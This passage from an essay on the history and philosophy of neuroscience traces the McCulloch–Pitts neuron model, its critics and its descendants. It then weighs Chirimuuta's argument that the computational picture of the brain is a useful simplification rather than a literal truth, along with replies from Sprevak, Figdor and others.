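| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, A and B each block the neuron that the other excites, so E does not fire. Such circuits are enough for simple arithmetic. When a computer adds two binary digits, exclusive-or gives the digit to write down and AND gives the digit to carry.

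McCulloch and Pitts used a sensory illusion as their own example. A cold object feels warm if it touches the skin only for a moment, but cold if it stays there. In their network, the "cold" neuron fires when the cold receptor has fired at each of the last two time steps. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and then stopped. They built this network from the same few parts, plus an extra neuron that delays a signal by one step.

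### What the paper proved

McCulloch and Pitts proved that anyone who knows the wiring of a network without loops can write a logical expression for when each neuron will fire, in terms of which input neurons fired at particular earlier steps. They also proved that, for any logical expression that is false when all its parts are false, someone can construct a network without loops that behaves as the expression specifies, perhaps after a delay. The expression must meet this condition because a neuron cannot fire if nothing has excited it.

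They also showed that some of their assumptions were not essential. If inhibition merely raised a neuron's threshold, other networks could do the same things with different timing. Similarly, a network that learns by forming new synapses could be replaced by a fixed network with loops. But they did not think this equivalence was a "factual explanation" of learning, which they believed involved lasting changes in the nervous system.

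Networks with loops are harder to analyse because activity can circulate indefinitely, so what a neuron does now may depend on something that happened long ago. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the mathematician Stephen Kleene, who took up the work in 1956, found this part of the paper obscure and worked through the problem in his own way.

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules, and it provides the standard definition of what can be computed. In a short remark in their paper, McCulloch and Pitts stated that a network with a tape, and with the means to read it and act on it, could compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. They called this "easily shown" and gave no proof. They added that networks with loops but no tape could compute some of these numbers but not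 all. A finite network has only finitely many states, so the unlimited memory has to come from the tape.

This shows what networks could do if neurons followed the five rules, not that the brain is a computer. McCulloch nevertheless wrote later that brains are "a very ill-understood variety of computing machines". The 1943 paper was also bold in places, claiming that both the form and the purpose of mental activity followed rigorously from the neurophysiology of the time.

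McCulloch and Pitts published before general-purpose electronic computers existed, and they did not build a device. Their method was closer to Rashevsky's idealized mathematics than to Walter's robots, and Rashevsky adopted it in 1945, as *Computer Simulation of Neural Networks Using Spreadsheets* (2018) describes. The mathematician John von Neumann then used their model in working out the logical design of digital computers. Brains and computers therefore resemble each other partly because a model of the brain influenced the design of the computer.

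### Contemporary doubts

Von Neumann was also one of the model's most careful critics. He pointed out that McCulloch and Pitts had not proved that any circuit designed by their method occurs in nature, or shown that the features of the nerve cell they left out didn't matter. He added that just describing the intended behaviour could be a considerable problem. The theorem guarantees a network for any behaviour that someone can specify exactly, but nobody has an exact specification of, say, recognizing a friend's face, and finding one may take most of the effort.

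McCulloch and Pitts had partly anticipated the first of these points. They wrote that quite different networks could produce the illusion of heat, and that nobody can infer a unique network from behaviour.

Adrian was more dismissive. He had helped to establish that nerve impulses are all-or-none, but in 1954 he remarked that what machines can teach us is "how our brains must differ from them". The remark was a quip rather than an argument, but he knew well how much of the nerve cell the model ignored.

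McCulloch, too, knew that real brains were more complex than the model, so its simplicity was deliberate. Powers argues that McCulloch's cybernetics was always partly biological and medical. McCulloch experimented on living animals, and patients with Parkinson's disease had led him to wonder whether their brains contained a "vicious circle" of activity.

### Networks that learn

The assumption that connections never change was the hardest to reconcile with psychology. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, lasting changes in the cells strengthen the connection between them. Hebb took much from the reflex tradition, in which Pavlov had already explained conditioning by changes in brain pathways. But he broke with strict behaviourists by speculating about what happens between stimulus and response.

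Frank Rosenblatt acknowledged Hebb as an inspiration for the *perceptron* of 1958, an early artificial neural network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting its connections. Rosenblatt said it was extremely simplified compared with real neural networks, but expected it to share "some of the fundamental properties of intelligent systems in general". Walter had reasoned the same way about his tortoises. Later researchers dropped many details of the 1943 model, including all-or-none signals, but kept the idea of a neuron as a unit that combines inputs and produces an output. Today's deep learning systems descend from this work.

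### How much of reflex theory survived?

Chirimuuta argues that cybernetics continued the reflex tradition more than it overthrew it. Both borrowed their methods from the physical sciences and assumed that a machine could in principle do what a nervous system does. Both also gave little attention to the animal's agency, which was Goldstein's main complaint. There were also personal links. Abraham mentions that McCulloch attended Hull's seminar at Yale in 1936, and that his senior collaborator there, Dusser de Barenne, had worked in Sherrington's laboratory.

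Carr (2020), in *‘Ghastly marionettes’ and the political metaphysics of cognitive liberalism*, emphasises the break more. Behaviourism had been useful to the American military during the Second World War, but in the 1950s people increasingly associated it with totalitarianism. This is compatible with much of Chirimuuta's account, because scientists can reject a school for political reasons and still keep many of its methods.

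There was also a scientific break, illustrated by the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes. In 1938 Tolman concluded that he could not explain how the rats learned their way without assuming something inside them that came between stimulus and response. Goldstein thought this vindicated his rejection of reflex theory. Many later writers instead counted Tolman's work as the start of the cognitive revolution, in which psychologists explained behaviour by internal representations such as maps. It became respectable again to study what happens inside the animal, but mostly as computation. Chirimuuta seems right that this was not what Goldstein wanted.

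Her history is less convincing as a single line from the reflex to the computer. Dewhurst, in *Cybernetics, Computationalism, and Enactivism*, argues that cybernetics also led to enactivism, a group of views that explain cognition largely through the body and its interaction with the environment. Enactivists deny that computational explanation comes first, and some deny that the brain computes at all. Walter's tortoises fit this ancestry well, because their apparent exploration depended on the room as much as on their circuits. According to Dewhurst, many cyberneticians thought of a computer as a physical machine, and only from the 1960s onwards, with the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor, was computation understood mainly in terms of abstract representations. If so, the computing brain was one of at least two theories that researchers could have developed from cybernetics.

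Neuroscientists also did not need the computer analogy to use mathematics. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of the action potential that Chirimuuta calls arguably the most successful quantitative model in the history of neuroscience. They compared the neuron's membrane to a simple electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, and charged particles flow through it more or less easily depending on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley used equations for these continuous changes to calculate the shape of the all-or-none spike that McCulloch and Pitts had assumed. Their model still compares the neuron to an artifact, but it does not require the neuron to compute anything. It explains how a neuron produces a spike, but not what a pattern of spikes contributes to seeing a candle or reaching for it.

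## Was the computing brain discovered, or adopted because it simplifies?

Computationalism became the leading theory in neuroscience, although neuroscientists could use mathematics without it. In "Your Brain Is Like a Computer", a chapter of *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta says a full explanation would have to include historical and social causes. Her simpler explanation is that computationalism gives neuroscientists a very useful, perhaps indispensable, way to simplify the brain.

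### What neuroscientists could ignore

If a neuron's function is to gather inputs, calculate something from them and send the result down its axon, neuroscientists can separate information processing from the "metabolic support" that keeps it going. Their theories then have to explain only the processing. Metabolic support covers the glia, the blood vessels and the immune system, as well as much of the chemistry inside the neuron itself.

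Seymour Papert, a pioneer of AI, wrote in 1965 of the "liberating effect" of thinking like McCulloch and Pitts. Their model neuron was only a rule, so researchers could study how the nervous system coordinates behaviour without considering the biology of individual cells.

Chirimuuta thinks this convenience largely explains why the *neuron doctrine* has lasted. The doctrine holds that the single neuron is the unit that receives, processes and sends information in the nervous system. Many findings count against it, and the philosopher Rosa Cao has proposed treating synapses and glia as functional units too. But there are far too many synapses to record from them all. Chirimuuta adds that perception and decision-making involve large populations of cells, so a description at the level of neurons may be good enough. So a neuroscientist can have good reasons to keep using the doctrine while believing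 it is false.

### Which causes to test

An experimenter who wants to know why a neuron responds as it does has thousands of things to try. She could block some of its ion channels (the pores that let charged particles through the membrane), stimulate its receptors, or alter the genes for its proteins. Suppose there are only 20 such factors, each either on or off. Testing all 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations at ten minutes each would take about twenty years of continuous work. If every factor acted independently, twenty experiments might be enough, but in a living cell the factors often interact.

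The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. Chirimuuta doesn't object to this criterion, but experimenters can't use it to choose which parts to test first. For that, they can use a hypothesis about the neuron's function. If the hypothesis is that only total excitation minus total inhibition decides whether a neuron fires faster or slower, they can disregard which neurotransmitters are involved and where the synapses are. Chirimuuta stresses that these details do affect the neuron in ways the net total doesn't capture, but experimenters ignore them to make the work possible.

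The neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin described another way machines guide research. A researcher chooses a task, such as finding the edges in a photograph, works out what calculations it requires, and builds a program that performs them. The researcher then uses the program as a guide to what to look for in the brain. Lettvin wrote in 1988 that neuroscientists, more than other researchers, "must know what to look for in order to recognize it". When critics complained that the models did not resemble brains, he answered that a "working golem" was better than total ignorance. Chirimuuta thinks the problem has got worse since then. She quotes the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who compares each advance in recording technology to opening a Pandora's box of new complexity.

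### Did usefulness make the theory dominant?

This explains why neuroscientists would value computationalism, but the historical evidence that they adopted it for that reason is weaker. Papert and Lettvin wrote these passages as introductions to McCulloch's collected essays, and Lettvin had worked with McCulloch and Pitts, so both were sympathetic to the theory. Still, the passages show that people close to the theory openly valued it for what it let them leave out.

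Simplification can't alone explain computationalism's success, because reflex theory and Rashevsky's mathematical biology also simplified drastically, and neither lasted as a general framework. Chirimuuta's partial answer is that computationalism includes an account of what each part of the brain is for, which reflex theory lacked. To go further, a historian would need to find out why neuroscientists said they chose the computational approach, and whether they also chose it when other approaches offered more money and prestige.

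Even then, the theory might have been useful because it was true. Chirimuuta argues against this possibility by examining how a successful model came to fit the brain.

### Marr and Ullman's edge detector

An edge in an image is a place where the brightness changes abruptly. In 1981 David Marr and Shimon Ullman published a model that detects edges with a function called the *Laplacian of a Gaussian*. The Gaussian blurs the image slightly by averaging each point with its neighbours, giving the nearest the most weight. The Laplacian then measures how much each point differs in brightness from the points around it.

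A simplified version uses a single row of points and no blurring. The result at each point is the sum of its two neighbours' brightness minus twice its own. The table shows a grey area (20) next to a lighter one (30) in one row and next to a darker one (10) in the other. Both rows continue at the same brightness beyond each end.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
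| Brightness, grey to light | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness, grey to dark | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The result is zero wherever the brightness is constant, and it changes sign at the edge. A dark edge gives the same numbers as a light one, but with the signs reversed.

Marr and Ullman compared their model with published recordings from the cat's retina and from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to the cortex. Like the model, the cells showed peaks of activity as an edge passed. Marr proposed that the cells carry this function, with one type for the positive values and another for the negative ones. But the cells responded more strongly to a light edge on a grey background than to a dark edge, and Marr did not remark on the difference. Chirimuuta says that Marr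 treated it as noise, and that another scientist could equally well have treated it as a signal and chosen a different function.

She infers from cases like this that the mathematical pattern a model shares with the brain depends partly on scientists' choices about what to record, average and ignore. She calls this view *formal idealism*, though she does not think scientists make patterns up from nothing. The literal interpretation assumes *formal realism*, on which the pattern is there whatever scientists do. Chirimuuta compares the formal realist to someone who picks all the leaves off a tree and says that only the trunk and branches are essential to it. A botanist can find a leafless drawing useful without believing that leaves are inessential to the tree.

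Scientists make some of these choices before they have data to model. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetized animals while showing them spots and bars of light. Some of the neurons were "simple cells", which later researchers described as adding up the light in some parts of the visual field and subtracting the light in others. Chirimuuta argues that the experiments helped make these cells' responses simple. Anaesthesia removed the effects of attention and behaviour, and a plain bar left many other neurons inactive that would have altered the response to a natural scene. Hubel had earlier recorded from awake cats and reported no qualitative difference, but later studies with more complicated images found more complicated responses.

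The simple cells support formal idealism better than Marr's edges do. The difference between light and dark edges shows up in averaged responses, so it isn't noise in the usual sense of trial-to-trial variation. A formal realist can say that Marr's model was only approximately right because it left out a real feature of the cells, and that a model with separate strengths for light and dark would be closer. Experimenters could also test whether later stages of the visual system use the difference.

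In the 2026 symposium that Haueis summarizes, the philosopher Zoe Drayson makes a more general objection. She grants that scientists' practical aims may shape how they acquire knowledge, but denies that this counts against a realist view of that knowledge. She also thinks a realist can accept very convoluted theories, so the brain's complexity doesn't count against realism either.

### From useful to true

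Marr concluded from his model's fit to the data that the cells compute the model's function. Chirimuuta rejects this inference because scientists often make good predictions with models they know to be partly false, such as the liquid-drop model of the nucleus. A literalist may reply that the computer comparison would not be so useful unless it captured the brain's real structure. She answers that this reply assumes the very point in dispute, that models work only to the extent that they are faithful.

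She is right that usefulness alone doesn't establish the literal interpretation, but that interpretation could still be true. Even the liquid-drop model works partly because the particles in a nucleus, like those in a drop, attract mainly their near neighbours. A computational model might likewise get something important right about the brain while getting much else wrong.

To explain why so many scientists take the analogy literally, Chirimuuta turns to Canguilhem, who observed in 1963 that biologists tend to read too much into their models, more than physicists do. A physicist who compares two inorganic things has little reason to think they are the same kind of thing, but a biologist who compares an organism with a machine seems close to explaining life in purely physical terms, which makes the literal reading attractive. Canguilhem thought cybernetic models were a good example, especially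 robots that moved like animals. His explanation is plausible, but it concerns scientists' motives, so it doesn't show that the literal reading is false.

### The case that brains really compute

Anyone who claims that the brain literally computes has to explain what makes a physical object a computer. If an object computes whenever someone can match its successive states to the steps of a computation, then almost everything computes, including a stone warming in the sun if the matching is contrived enough. Philosophers call this the triviality objection. Chirimuuta considers it an advantage of the analogical interpretation that its supporters do not have to answer this objection.

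Literalists have tried to answer it with stricter theories of physical computation. One of the best known comes from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who holds that computation is *medium-independent*, meaning that the same computation can run in different materials, just as people can add with beads, gears or transistors. In *The case against medium independence* (2024), Chirimuuta objects that Piccinini wrongly assumes most signalling in the brain is medium-independent too. A literalist can reply that every computer depends on its materials in some way. A calculator fails if its chip overheats, but this doesn't show that only silicon can add. To refute Piccinini, Chirimuuta would need to show that nothing else could carry out the same operations as neurons, not just that neurons signal in their own way.

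Another argument relies on how computer scientists use the word "computer". They commonly apply it to anything that could in principle calculate whatever a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program step by step, so the brain is literally a computer by this definition. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish computationalism, which is a theory about how brains do things like recognize faces. A brain that can follow a program might still recognize a face in some other way.

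Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, takes the literal view seriously but asks for empirical criteria. He argues that without them, whether something computes depends on perspective, especially when nobody designed it as a computer. In the 2026 symposium, Danielle Williams defends a version of computationalism meant to avoid this problem. On the accounts she discusses, a cognitive system may compute even if the brain does not literally implement the descriptions in scientists' models.

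### Calculators, compilers and evolution

In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Sprevak accepts that computational models simplify the brain, but denies that this makes them mere analogies. People say that a pocket calculator computes addition, although addition applies to all numbers and the calculator handles only numbers with a limited number of digits. Programmers describe what a computer does in terms of the code they wrote, although another program, the compiler, has reordered and rewritten that code before the machine runs it. Both descriptions are idealizations, but calculators and computers are still the clearest examples of things that literally compute.

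Chirimuuta agreed that idealization alone does not show that a system isn't computing. But she replied that engineers build a calculator so that its physical states match the computation closely enough, and she saw no reason to think that evolution has worked like a computer engineer. Sprevak suggested that it might have, because staying alive poses computational problems that natural selection could have tuned brains to solve. The philosopher Mohan Matthen added that brains may have a correct computational interpretation even though no designer supplied one.

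Chirimuuta then specified that her argument concerns digital computers. Their designers separate hardware from software, so what the machine does depends little on its material structure, whereas in organisms structure and function usually depend on each other. In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, she adds that the nervous system also differs in having no clean division between input, computation and output, a point that recalls Dewey's complaint about the reflex arc. But she allowed that brains might be much more like analog computers, which work with continuously varying physical quantities.

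This partly answers an objection from Burnston, who says the book ignores analog computation even though neuroscientists now readily describe the changing activity of whole populations of neurons as computing. But it also weakens Chirimuuta's case, because some of the neuroscientists she counts as literalists already deny that the brain is a digital computer. If her argument applies only to digital computers, they can accept it and still say that the brain computes.

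Burnston also accuses Chirimuuta of inconsistency. She says without qualification that the brain could not be a computer, but on her own view every description of the brain depends on some simplifying framework. The objection does not affect her more cautious claim that the success of computational models doesn't settle whether the brain is a computer.

### Does simplifying rule out explaining?

In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Figdor asks why artificial neural networks could not explain some things about cognition even though they leave out biological features. She notes that a tourist map leaves out most of a town but still shows correctly where the landmarks are, and that the Hodgkin–Huxley model captures something about neural activity without explaining all of it. In her view, Chirimuuta needs to say which of the omitted biological features matter, and why.

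Chirimuuta replied that the units in these networks have no anatomy, and that the networks leave out the brain's biochemistry and many of the processes by which it learns. She also argued that, as a general principle of biology, function depends on structure. A protein does what it does because of how it is folded, and likewise nobody can replicate what a brain does, "except in a very gross way", without replicating some of its structure. She concluded that the laws of nature prevent a digital computer from reproducing general intelligence together with sentience. Figdor accepted that the brain is complex, but did not see how its complexity showed this was impossible.

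Figdor seems right about this. A pacemaker shares almost no structure with the heart cells whose work it takes over, but it keeps the heart beating. Chirimuuta could call that a gross replication, but then she needs to say when a replication is too coarse for thought or experience.

In the 2026 symposium, Zed Adams and Jake Browning distinguish two arguments that only living things have minds. One is that the brain's chemical and electrical processes are too intertwined for a digital system to emulate. The other is that brains use far less energy than the best artificial computers. They ask which argument Chirimuuta endorses and whether the two are compatible. The energy argument looks weaker, since an inefficient machine may still work. PhilPeople lists Chirimuuta's response to all seven commentaries in the same journal issue.

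### What artificial neural networks add

Artificial neural networks, the descendants of the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, now write software and work as "agents" that pursue a user's goal through many steps. Their success shows that much intelligent behaviour does not require living cells, but it does not show that brains produce that behaviour in the same way. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, Chirimuuta points out that neuroscientists use such networks as stand-ins for brains although nobody understands the networks well. Burnston thinks she gives up on understanding them too early. Some of her examples have dated. In an earlier post, also called *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, she said advanced programs found it hard to learn from a single example, which language models now often manage. Her replies to Figdor rely more on sentience, since she grants that computers perform great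 feats of intelligence without it. A software agent can also finish a long task without agency in Goldstein's sense, the self-determined activity of an organism, because someone else supplies its goal and keeps it running.
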